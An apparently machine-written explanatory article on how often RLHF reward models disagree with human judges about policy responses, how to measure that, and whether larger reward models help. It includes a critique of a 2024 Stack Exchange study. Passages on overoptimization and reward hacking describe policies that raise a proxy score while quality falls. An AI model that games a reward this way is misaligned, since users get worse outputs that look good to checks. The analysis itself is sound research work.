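# How often reward models and people disagree about responses from different language models, and whether larger reward models disagree less

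## Reward models, policies and why their match matters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. People first compare pairs of responses and pick the better one in each pair. A second model, the reward model, learns from these picks to score any response. Further training then changes the language model, called the policy in this setting, so that its responses score higher. The score replaces human judgment in this last stage, so the result depends on how often the higher-scoring response is the one a person would prefer.

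*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of short clips and marked the one they liked better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) described how OpenAI had applied the method to GPT-3 to make InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers do not need a reward model for every task. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a program can often check an answer in mathematics or coding directly. A program cannot check helpfulness, tone or style in this way, so developers use a reward model for them.

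### From a choice to a score

Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. One person asked, "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that it is good to check a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

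The record holds a prompt, two responses and a choice, but no reason for the choice. GPT-4's answer was correct, but it was also longer and more careful, so a reward model that had learned to reward length would predict this choice as well as one that had learned to reward truth. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives length as an example of what a reward model may learn to reward. The two models would predict different choices only when the longer response is not better, and the training data may contain few such cases.

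Developers usually build the reward model from a language model. They replace the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The training set had about 33,000 prompts, and the reward model had 6 billion parameters.

To get from scores to predictions about people, the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

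$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings similarly gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. Suppose GPT-4's answer scores 1.5 and Flan-T5-XXL's scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is 0.73, so the reward model predicts that people would choose GPT-4's answer 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

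Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. The loss for one pair, which training tries to lower on average over all pairs, is

$$L = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is largest when the reward model confidently prefers the rejected response. It is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower, and 3.05 if it scores 3 points lower.

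These formulas use only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would change neither the predictions nor the loss, so a score of 1.5 means nothing on its own. The natural test of a reward model is therefore how it ranks pairs of responses. Its agreement rate is the share of pairs on which it gives the higher score to the response that a person chose, and its mismatch rate is one minus the agreement rate.

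### From a score to a new policy

In the last stage the policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (for InstructGPT it was proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable. InstructGPT's developers used about 31,000 prompts for this stage, with no human labels. The usual objective is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \tau \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

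The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$, which measures how far the probabilities that the policy $\pi$ gives to responses have moved from those of the starting policy $\pi_0$. The coefficient $\tau$ sets the weight of the penalty. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that language models trained without this penalty often end up writing nonsense that scores highly.

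A simpler technique, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest. This also selects responses by score, so the same worries apply.

### Why the policy leaves the reward model's data behind

The reward model learned from responses that an earlier policy wrote. For InstructGPT, most of the comparisons came from policies trained only to imitate responses written by people (supervised training), and a smaller part came from policies already trained with PPO. PPO is meant to change what the policy writes, so the reward model must then judge responses that differ from those it learned from. This difference is called distribution shift. Casper and colleagues write that the reward model tends to be inaccurate away from its training data, "precisely where the policy will learn to go".

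Developers normally check a reward model by its held-out accuracy, which is its agreement rate with people on pairs that it has not seen but that come from the same source as its training data. Because the same earlier policies wrote both sets of pairs, high held-out accuracy is good evidence about responses like theirs but much weaker evidence about the responses of a policy that has since changed.

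*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a small numerical example. For some prompt, the starting policy can give only three responses. It gives a good one and a middling one 49% of the time each, and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward model's score is weighted 60% on true acceptability and 40% on an irrelevant feature that the bad response has in abundance. The scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the bad response narrowly ranks first.

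If we draw two different responses from the starting policy, they are nearly always the good one and the middling one. The reward model ranks that pair correctly, so its agreement with the truth is 92%. We can calculate the effect of training exactly because the penalized objective has a known solution, in which each response's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\tau}$ and the results are rescaled to sum to one. A smaller $\tau$ means a weaker penalty and stronger optimization.

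| Policy | Good / middling / bad response | Average score | Average true acceptability | Agreement on pairs of different responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 49% / 49% / 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 92% |
| τ = 0.05 | 89% / 5% / 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 | 48% |
| τ = 0.01 | 77% / 0% / 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0% |
| τ = 0.005 | 31% / 0% / 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0% |

The reward model is the same in every row. Only the mix of responses changes, and with it the pairs that the reward model has to rank. Notice the second row, too. Agreement has already dropped to 48% there, although the responses are better on average than at the start. Training has nearly eliminated the middling response, and the easy comparison has gone with it. So a fall in agreement does not by itself show that training has done harm. (Three responses are a toy, of course, and the size of the fall here is no guide to real policies.)

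Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that more comparisons from the starting policy help only up to a point. With unlimited data, the reward model converges to the best available fit to people's choices among the starting policy's responses, which is generally not the best fit for a later policy's responses. Their argument assumes that the reward model cannot reproduce human preferences exactly. A larger reward model can represent more complicated preferences, so what it learns from old responses might hold up better on new ones, but the argument does not establish whether it does.

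Ackermann and colleagues directly show the drop in accuracy only in a toy task, where the "responses" are points on a plane and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. In that task, accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed. Their language model tests are harder to interpret. On a summarization task, they retrained the reward model, giving more weight to old comparisons that resembled the current policy's responses. The policy's win rate against reference summaries, as decided by a reference judge (a large model that stands in for people), rose from 59.6% to 71.7%. But measuring the KL penalty from a more recent policy, without changing the reward model, already raised the win rate to 67.5%. The better reward model therefore accounts for about four points of the gain, with one training run per method.

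The last two rows of the table also illustrate overoptimization, which means training a policy so hard on a reward model's score that the score keeps rising while the quality people see falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, connect it with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their experiments, the true score, given by a reference judge, rose and then fell as optimization continued. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" only for the stage where the true score falls.

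An imperfect reward model does not always lead to this outcome. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a reward model that scores every response too high by the same amount. It still ranks all responses correctly, so picking the top scorer from ever more samples does no damage. The damage depends on whether the errors are correlated with the responses that training favours. A reward can also remain accurate while the policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy through all 100 steps of training. That policy had only 1.7 billion parameters, and its accuracy was measured against an answer key. Human preferences have no answer key, so the result is only weak evidence of how well reward models agree with people.

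The standard remedy is to collect new human comparisons of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this slows overoptimization, but that the gains shrink with each round.

### Objective mismatch, and what there is to measure

Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call the general problem objective mismatch. The term comes from model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to predict how its surroundings will respond and uses those predictions to choose actions. Better predictions do not always lead to better actions. A similar mismatch can arise between three parts of RLHF. Developers train the reward model to predict held-out human choices, train the policy to raise the reward model's score, and evaluate the finished policy with other tests. Lambert and Calandra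 argue that nobody has shown that performance on these three measures rises together. Their paper is a position paper and does not test how the measures are related.

The link between reward model and policy raises two questions that experiments can answer: how often reward models and people disagree about the responses that policies write, and whether larger reward models disagree with people less. The second question matters in practice because a larger reward model needs more computing power, while new human comparisons take people's time.

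Raw mismatch rates are easy to misread because people also disagree with each other. In a 2024 experiment on Stack Exchange answers, the mismatch rate was 35 to 40%, compared with the 50% expected from chance. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three well-known projects, counting agreement among labelers and between labelers and researchers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models matched the choices of the labelers they had learned from 72.4% of the time. The reward models' mismatch rate was therefore nearly 28%, about the same as another labeler's would have been. A mismatch rate this high can occur without any drift in the policy.

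The agreement gap, which is held-out accuracy minus the agreement rate on a given policy's responses, isolates drift. (*From Approximation to Emergence* defines much the same thing as the "reward-model generalization gap".) One reward model might have a held-out accuracy of 65% and agree with people on 64% of a new policy's pairs. Its mismatch rate is high, at 36%, but its agreement gap is one point. A second might score 85% on held-out pairs and 70% on the new policy's, which gives it a lower mismatch rate of 30% but a gap of 15 points. Fresh comparisons from the new policy are the obvious thing to try for the second reward model. They would probably do little for the first, which was already inaccurate before the policy changed. A larger reward model could also have a lower mismatch rate but the same gap, if its accuracy improved equally on old and new responses.

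## How a mismatch rate is measured and how low it can go

Both the mismatch rate and the agreement gap depend on how often the reward model and people agree about a particular policy's responses. Measuring this agreement rate is simple, but choices in the procedure can change the result by ten points or more for the same reward model.

### From prompts to a percentage

Researchers first choose the prompts. To measure an agreement gap, they should take these from the same source as the held-out prompts, because otherwise the gap mixes the effect of new responses with the effect of new prompts. They then sample responses from one or more policies. If the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are, is low, two responses from one policy may be nearly identical, and people will have little reason to prefer either.

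Next, people compare the responses in each pair. They should see the two in random order, without knowing which policy wrote which response or which one the reward model scored higher. How often people agree depends partly on the instructions they are given. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that judge responses about images, had three annotators judge each pair, and better instructions raised the share of comparisons without disagreement from 63% to 75%.

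The reward model then scores both responses in every pair. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give a formula for the agreement rate that also covers ties. For $n$ pairs, where $y_i^+$ is the response that the person chose in pair $i$ and $y_i^-$ is the other one,

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{1}[r(y_i^+) > r(y_i^-)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[r(y_i^+) = r(y_i^-)]\right)$$

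The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A tie counts as half a point, which is the average score from breaking it with a coin toss. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs the reward model agrees with the person on 590, disagrees on 380 and gives equal scores on 30. The agreement rate is (590 + 15)/1,000, or 60.5%, and the mismatch rate is 39.5%.

A reward model that outputs a number with many decimals rarely produces exact ties, but a language model that gives marts out of ten often does. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), which tests how reward models cope with different tastes, gives credit only for a strictly higher score. Under that rule, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model, scored 43.8% when it rated each response separately, which is worse than a coin toss. It scored 66.8% with another scoring method. Frequent ties are the most likely reason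 for the lower figure.

Generative reward models that read both responses together can also change their verdict depending on which response comes first. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of professional designers' preferences among AI-generated designs, tested six such judges by showing them each pair in both orders, and counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie. The verdict changed on 78% of pairs for a judge with 4 billion parameters and on 46% for one with 32 billion from the same family, but their agreement with the designers was almost the same, at 53.0% and 53.6%. On the pairs where the verdict stayed the same, agreement ranged from 55% to 66% across the six judges. It tended to be highest for the judges most affected by order, so dropping the ties would have made those judges look best.

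People can be undecided too. *DualEval* (2026), which checked two reward models against human choices, kept only pairs with a clear human winner. Removing close calls usually raises the agreement rate. The designers in *TASTE* could only answer "I prefer left" or "I prefer right". This keeps close calls in the data, and when people are indifferent, about half of their labels will differ from the reward model's choice, whichever response it prefers.

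### Pairs from one policy or from two

Same-policy pairs are closer to training, where the reward model ranks one policy's responses against each other. Cross-policy pairs are more like a comparison of finished models, and they can overstate how well a reward model judges individual responses. Suppose people prefer policy A's response to policy B's in 70% of pairs. A reward model that always picks A's response will agree with them 70% of the time without judging the quality of any response. It only has to recognize A's style, which could be as simple as longer answers or more headings.

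That scorer would be useless for training A further. If it gives all of A's responses the same score, its agreement rate on pairs from A alone is 50%. A cross-policy agreement rate should therefore be compared with the share of pairs that the more popular policy wins (70% here), not only with 50%.

Same-policy pairs are also harder for people to judge. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) cites human-human agreement of about 65% on pairs from one trained policy and 80% on easier pairs, which compare a policy's summary with one written by a person. A reward model could therefore have a higher mismatch rate in a same-policy study than in a cross-policy study simply because the pairs were closer in quality.

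Cross-policy studies can mislead in the other direction as well. Researchers often use a reward model to estimate a win rate, the share of pairs in which people would prefer A. Suppose the true win rate is 55% and the reward model picks the wrong response in 40% of pairs, whichever policy wrote the better one. The estimated win rate is then

$$0.55 \times 0.60 + 0.45 \times 0.40 = 0.51$$

A still leads, but its lead has shrunk by four-fifths. At the usual 5% significance level, it takes about 800 comparisons to have an 80% chance of telling a 55% win rate from an even contest, and nearly 20,000 for a 51% win rate.

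Suppose A truly wins 55 of 100 pairs, and a reward model gets 20 of A's wins and 20 of B's wins wrong. The errors cancel out, so the model reports the correct win rate of 55% for A despite a mismatch rate of 40%. The always-A scorer has a lower mismatch rate, 30% in its own example, but all its errors favor A, so it reports a win rate of 100%. A reward model can therefore agree with people on more pairs and still give a worse estimate of how two policies compare.

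### Picking the best of several

Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model to pick the top response in a group, so agreement on pairs only indirectly measures how well the model will do. Best-of-N accuracy measures this directly, as the share of prompts for which the reward model gives its highest score to the response marked as best among N candidates.

Zhou and Li report both measures. For each of 1,097 instances, language models wrote four responses in contrasting styles, then wrote a separate prompt to suit each response. For example, a terse, formal answer goes with a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while a chatty one goes with a request for an explanation to use with teenagers at a safety workshop. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest accuracy on pairs, ranking 70% of them correctly, but it picked the right response out of four only 49% of the time (chance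 is 25%).

If the three comparisons that the right response has to win were independent, we would expect $0.7^3$, or 34%. The actual figure is higher because errors bunch together. A good response with too low a score tends to lose to several rivals at once, which spoils one prompt instead of three. Two reward models with the same agreement rate on pairs can therefore differ in best-of-N accuracy, depending on how their errors fall. (The labels in this test come from how the language models built the prompts and not from human choices, so these figures do not give a mismatch rate with people.)

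A human version costs more, since people have to read all N responses to each prompt. Most studies of mismatch use pairs.

### The agreement ceiling

Even a perfect reward model would have some mismatch with human votes, because people disagree with each other. Gooding and Mansoor print two pairs of summaries, each with 22 human votes. For a post about a road trip across the United States, the votes split 11 to 11. For a post about dating a married man, all 22 votes went to the same summary. A reward model can prefer only one summary in each pair, so it can match all 22 votes on the second pair but at most 11 on the first.

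In general, let $p$ be the chance that a random labeler prefers the first response in a pair. Two independent labelers agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, since they can both prefer the first response or both prefer the second. The reward model picks one response per pair, so it agrees with people most often when it picks the one the majority prefers. It then matches a random labeler with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is larger.

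Both expressions become simpler if we write $d = |2p - 1|$ for how far opinion leans to one side. An even split has $d = 0$ and a unanimous pair has $d = 1$. The chance that two labelers agree becomes $(1 + d^2)/2$, and the chance that the perfect reward model matches a labeler becomes $(1 + d)/2$. Averaging over all pairs gives the human-human agreement $H$ and the agreement ceiling $C$:

$$H = \frac{1 + \mathbb{E}[d^2]}{2}, \qquad C = \frac{1 + \mathbb{E}[d]}{2}$$

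Since $d$ lies between 0 and 1, $d^2$ is never larger than $d$, so the ceiling is never lower than human-human agreement. There is an upper limit as well. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so $\mathbb{E}[d]$ is at most $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[d^2]}$, which equals $\sqrt{2H - 1}$. Together,

$$H \le C \le \frac{1 + \sqrt{2H - 1}}{2}$$

If two labelers agree on 70% of pairs, the highest accuracy a reward model can reach against single labels is somewhere between 70% and 81.6%. Even a perfect reward model would therefore disagree with the label on 18.4% to 30% of pairs.

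Where the ceiling falls in this range depends on how disagreement is spread across pairs. If people are unanimous on 40% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, two labelers agree 70% of the time. The perfect reward model also agrees with a labeler 70% of the time, because it can match them only half the time on the evenly split pairs. If opinion instead splits 82 to 18 on every pair, two labelers still agree about 70% of the time, but the perfect reward model, which always sides with the majority, matches a labeler 82% of the time.

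The same two quantities appear in the theory of nearest-neighbor classification, where a program labels a new case by copying the label of the most similar old one. With unlimited data, copying that label is like asking one more person about the same pair, so the program's error rate equals the rate at which two people disagree. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) uses both that rate, $2\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$, and the lowest possible error, $\mathbb{E}[\min(p, 1-p)]$. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved the inequality used for the upper limit in 1967.

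Even so, many researchers have treated human-human agreement as the most that a model can achieve. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested this belief by simulation. Two simulated annotators labeled cases at random, with probabilities that depended on a single number, and a simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of their labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.16 between the annotators and about 0.35 between the model and the annotators. When both labels are equally common, these values correspond to raw agreement of 58% and 67.5%. The model's 67.5% is consistent with the formula, which puts the ceiling for $H$ = 58% between 58% and 70%.

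The model has an advantage over a second annotator because its judgments don't vary randomly as the annotator's do. But it has to be a good model. When Richie and colleagues hid a variable that mattered enough to the annotators' choices, the model matched the annotators less well than they matched each other.

InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which puts the lowest possible mismatch rate between 16% and 27%. Its reward models had a mismatch rate of nearly 28%, so they may have been more than ten points above that minimum, even though they agreed with labelers about as often as another labeler would. In the example with a 39.5% mismatch rate, if $H$ were 70%, 18 to 30 points would be unavoidable and the remaining 10 to 21 would be the reward model's own errors.

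The ceiling applies to a reward model that scores responses the same way for every user. A model given information about the user could predict individual tastes and exceed the ceiling.

### Estimating the ceiling from a few votes

Two labels per pair are enough to estimate $H$, but not to locate $C$ within its range. With several votes per pair, treating the observed split as $p$ underestimates the lowest possible error, as *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proves. If people are evenly divided on every pair and each pair gets three votes, about a quarter of the pairs will get unanimous votes by chance and the rest will split 2–1, so the estimated error will average 25% when the true figure is 50%.

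*TASTE* has this problem. It reports a ceiling of 74.1%, which it describes as one designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four. But the formula is the share of all five designers who voted with the majority, so it counts each designer's own vote. Five people tossing coins would score 69%. From the published splits (17% of pairs were 5–0, 36% were 4–1 and 47% were 3–2), we can calculate that a designer agreed with the majority of the other four about 60% of the time, counting ties as half. The best model trained on the data agreed with the majority of all five 61.1% of the time. That is about level with a designer, whereas *TASTE* concludes that the model is 13 points behind.

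One remedy is to divide the labelers of each pair into two groups. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates the ceiling from one group and scores the model against the other. If a model beats the ceiling by more than sampling error allows, the method treats the result as a warning that the ceiling may be too low, the test labels may have leaked into training, or the ceiling and the model's score may have been calculated in different ways.

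### What majority labels change

Some studies compare the reward model's choice with the majority vote of several labelers instead of one labeler's choice. This makes the target less noisy without changing the reward model. If 82% of people prefer a response, a single labeler chooses it 82% of the time, the majority of three 91% and the majority of five 96%. On an evenly split pair, the majority of any odd number of labelers still chooses each response half the time.

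The table gives the range of mismatch rates that a perfect reward model could have at different levels of human-human agreement. The rate is lowest when people split in the same proportion on every pair, and highest when they are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest.

| Human-human agreement | Mismatch with one label | Mismatch with majority of three | Mismatch with majority of five |
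|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28–40% | 19–40% | 13–40% |
| 65% | 23–35% | 13–35% | 8–35% |
| 70% | 18–30% | 9–30% | 5–30% |
| 80% | 11–20% | 4–20% | 1–20% |

A mismatch rate of 25% may therefore be close to the lowest possible when measured against single labels, but far above it when measured against the majority of five labels. Two studies can also report different mismatch rates for the same reward model on the same pairs if they use different kinds of labels.

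Three annotators do not always produce a majority. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators each chose one of four labels for every sample. All three agreed on 39% of samples, exactly two agreed on 53%, and all three differed on 8%. Two annotators picked at random would therefore agree 57% of the time, compared with 25% if they both guessed. We cannot use this 57% as $H$ in the formulas above, because they assume only two options.

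### The share of close pairs

Reward models generally agree with people more often when people have a clear preference, so the mix of clear and close pairs affects the mismatch rate. For example, if a reward model agrees with people on 90% of clear pairs and 55% of close ones, its mismatch rate is 17% when 20% of the pairs are close. The same reward model has a mismatch rate of 31% when 60% are close.

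Training may make a policy's responses more alike, perhaps because nearly all of them are now good, and people will then agree less about which is better. If human-human agreement falls from 75% to 65%, the upper limit on the ceiling falls from 85% to 77%, and the lower limit falls by ten points. Even a perfect reward model could then show an agreement gap of eight to ten points. To distinguish this from a loss of reward model accuracy, researchers need at least two human labels each for some old pairs and some new ones.

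The pattern is not universal. On the designs in *TASTE*, the best model agreed with the majority on 65% of unanimous pairs, 60% of 4–1 pairs and 60% of 3–2 pairs, so a different mixture of pairs would have changed its overall rate very little. The model had learned the designers' taste only weakly, so its accuracy could not fall much further on the closer pairs.

### Sampling error

A study measures the mismatch rate on a sample of pairs, and another sample would give a somewhat different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for tests of language models, and they carry over directly to reward models. For a mismatch rate $m$ measured on $n$ independent pairs, the standard error is

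$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}$$

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. With 1,000 pairs and a mismatch rate of 39.5%, the standard error is 1.5 points and the interval runs from about 36.5% to 42.5%. With 100 pairs it would run from 30% to 49%.

An agreement gap is even less certain, because it is the difference between two measured rates. If a reward model agrees with people on 70% of 1,000 held-out pairs and 60.5% of 1,000 new ones, the gap is 9.5 points, plus or minus 4.2. A study of this size could easily miss a gap of three points.

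These formulas assume that the pairs are independent. When labelers rank several responses to one prompt, as InstructGPT's did, misunderstanding the prompt can affect many pairs. Miller recommends clustering the standard error, which here would mean by prompt. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering by passage tripled the standard error. A labeler who judges hundreds of pairs creates a similar dependence.

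### Comparing two reward models

To find out whether a larger reward model disagrees with people less than a smaller one, researchers should test both on the same human-labeled pairs of responses, so that the prompts and the noisy labels are the same for both. Pairs on which the models prefer the same response affect both mismatch rates equally, so the difference between the rates depends only on the pairs on which the models differ. If ties aren't allowed, exactly one model matches the human label on each of those pairs.

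*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) describes McNemar's test as the standard method for comparing two models on the same data. Suppose the two reward models differ on 200 of 1,000 pairs, and the larger one is right on 110 of these and the smaller one on 90. The larger model's mismatch rate is then two percentage points lower. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum, $(110 - 90)^2/200 = 2$. This is below 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so a difference this large could easily be due to chance.

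How many pairs would be enough? If the models differ on a share $q$ of the pairs and the true difference between their mismatch rates is $\delta$, then the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting it is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.960 + 0.842)^2 \, q}{\delta^2}$$

With $q$ = 20% and $\delta$ = 2 points, this gives about 3,900 pairs. If each model were tested on a separate set of pairs instead, with mismatch rates near 40%, each set would need about 9,400. Using the same pairs for both models reduces the number needed more when the models agree more often. Two sizes from one family, trained on the same comparisons, will probably agree more than two unrelated reward models.

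A sample of about 200 pairs can be enough to detect a large difference between two reward models, but not always a small one. In *DualEval*, one reward model agreed with people on 73.9% of 195 coding pairs and the other on 57.3%. That difference is statistically significant however much their errors overlap. On 200 miscellaneous pairs, the rates were 71.5% and 65.5%. If the two models differed on 30% of those pairs, the margin of error would be about 7.5 points, which is larger than the 6-point difference.

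Small studies also exaggerate the differences they do find, as Card and colleagues point out. With 1,000 pairs, of which the models differ on 200, an observed difference has to reach about 2.8 points to be significant. A true difference of two points will produce one that large less than a third of the time, and the study will then overstate it. Small samples can also reverse a ranking. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, Lin (2026) compared two methods on repeated random draws of 200 questions from a set of 900 about long videos. The method that was slightly better on the full set came out worse in 36% of the draws.

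Studies of reward model size usually compare more than two models. Five sizes give ten pairs to compare, and ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false positive. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore tests every pair and adjusts the significance levels for the number of tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired calculation to any number of models at once.

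A study can conclude that size makes no difference only if the whole confidence interval lies within a margin too small to matter. A non-significant result is not enough. With 1,000 shared pairs and two reward models that differ on 20% of them, an observed difference of zero in mismatch rate has an interval of plus or minus 2.8 percentage points. That rules out a five-point benefit from the larger model but not a two-point benefit.

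## Stack Exchange answers, 2024: about 40% mismatch at three model sizes

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *It Takes Two*, concluded that making a reward model larger does not bring it closer to human judgment. With base models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the reward model agreed with people on just over 60% of pairs at each size. People judged answers written by the policies themselves, so the experiment bears directly on how often mismatch occurs and whether size reduces it. But the figures support a weaker conclusion about size than the paper's.

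### Better models stop helping

Lu and colleagues began by studying how the quality of the policy and the reward model affects the outcome of RLHF. They used questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a network of sites where users vote on each other's answers. They followed the method of StackLLaMA, an earlier project that used PPO to train one of Meta's LLaMA models to answer Stack Exchange questions. Their policies and reward models all started from LLaMA2-7B, a later model in the same family.

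The researchers varied the amount of supervised training to get policies of different quality. They trained nine policies on 50 to 10,000 example answers each and used the base model, without this training, as the tenth. They also trained nine reward models on 50 to 100,000 pairs of answers each. A tenth reward model had an output layer with random weights, so its scores were meaningless. They then ran PPO on every combination of policy and reward model.

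GPT-4 rated each finished policy's answers to 1,000 test questions on a scale from 1 to 10. Held-out accuracy measured the reward models' quality. Better starting policies and better reward models generally led to better finished policies, but beyond a certain quality, improving either model brought no further gain. Lu and colleagues call this the saturation phenomenon.

They suspected that the reward model was scoring the policies' answers inaccurately, but a plateau can have other causes. Each PPO run lasted only 200 steps with 32 responses per step, or 6,400 responses in all, which may be too few to show the difference between a good reward model and a slightly better one.

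Factors other than accuracy also affect how well a reward model trains a policy. A reward model that scores three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 ranks them in the same order as one that scores them 1, 2 and 3, but it may push the policy towards the best answer much more weakly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) tested a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores varied little, and the policy improved more slowly with it than with less accurate ones. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained with it.

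Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that results can be much worse when the reward model and the policy come from different lines of models. This is unlikely to be the cause of the mismatch in the Stack Exchange experiment, where both came from LLaMA2.

### People judge the policies' answers

Before asking people, Lu and colleagues checked whether the questions were the problem. They had used separate parts of the dataset for supervised training, the reward model and PPO, and a model might do worse on questions from a part it had not learned from. But on the PPO questions, the policy kept 96% of its quality, and the reward model distinguished good reference answers from worse ones about as well as before. The likely problem was therefore the policies' own answers.

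The human test used a sample of 1,000 PPO questions, each answered by the best and the fifth best of the ten policies. If the ranking follows the amount of training, these two had learned from 10,000 and 800 examples respectively. Annotators with expertise in computer science, who could use tools such as search engines, picked the better answer without knowing which policy had written it. The best reward model scored the same answers, and its choice differed from the human one on about 40% of the pairs.

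Both policies had gone through supervised training only, so the test measures mismatch at the start of PPO, before the policy could exploit the reward model's errors. It does not measure how mismatch changes during PPO. There was already a distribution shift at the start, because the reward model was trained on answers that people had posted on Stack Exchange but scored answers from a language model.

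These pairs also compared answers from different policies, and Lu and colleagues do not state how often people preferred the better policy's answers. If people did so 60% of the time, a scorer that picked that policy's answers by style alone would have agreed with people as often as the reward model did.

The abstract and introduction give a mismatch rate of 35% for this test. The section that describes the test puts it at about 40%, and an appendix gives an agreement rate of 60.5%, which means a mismatch rate of 39.5%. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, and the latest version of the paper, from June 2024, still contains both figures. The entry for *It Takes Two* on the International Conference on Machine Learning website and the description that Lu and colleagues provide with their code both repeat the 35%. The 39.5% figure is safer because it fits both the description of the test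 and the results for the other two model sizes.

### What ten times the parameters changed

The evidence on size comes from one short appendix, which covers LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA2-70B. Its table lists policy performance as 66.1, 66.9 and 67.6 and reward model performance as 5.24, 5.30 and 5.35, but these columns appear to be swapped. GPT-4 rated policies on a scale with a maximum of 10, so no policy could score 66, and a reward model that ranked only 5% of pairs correctly would be far worse than chance. We can calculate the agreement gap after swapping the columns back.

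| Base model | Held-out accuracy | Agreement on policies' answers | Mismatch rate | Agreement gap | GPT-4's rating of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 66.1% | 60.5% | 39.5% | 5.6 points | 5.24 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 66.9% | 60.7% | 39.3% | 6.2 points | 5.30 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 67.6% | 60.4% | 39.6% | 7.2 points | 5.35 |

The 7B reward model disagreed with the held-out labels on 33.9% of pairs and with the annotators on 39.5% of pairs of the policies' answers, so most of the mismatch was already present on held-out data. Lu and colleagues write that the reward model does well on standard preference benchmarks but struggles with the policy's responses. However, its 66% accuracy on held-out data is not obviously good, and accuracy was less than six points lower on the policies' answers.

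Even these six points may not all come from the new answers, because the labels changed too. The held-out labels came from votes by the sites' users, and the new labels came from annotators. Like a majority label, a vote total is usually easier to predict than one person's choice, so the reward model could agree with the votes more often even if it judged both kinds of answer equally well. But votes may also depend partly on how early someone posted an answer, which could make the model agree with them less often.

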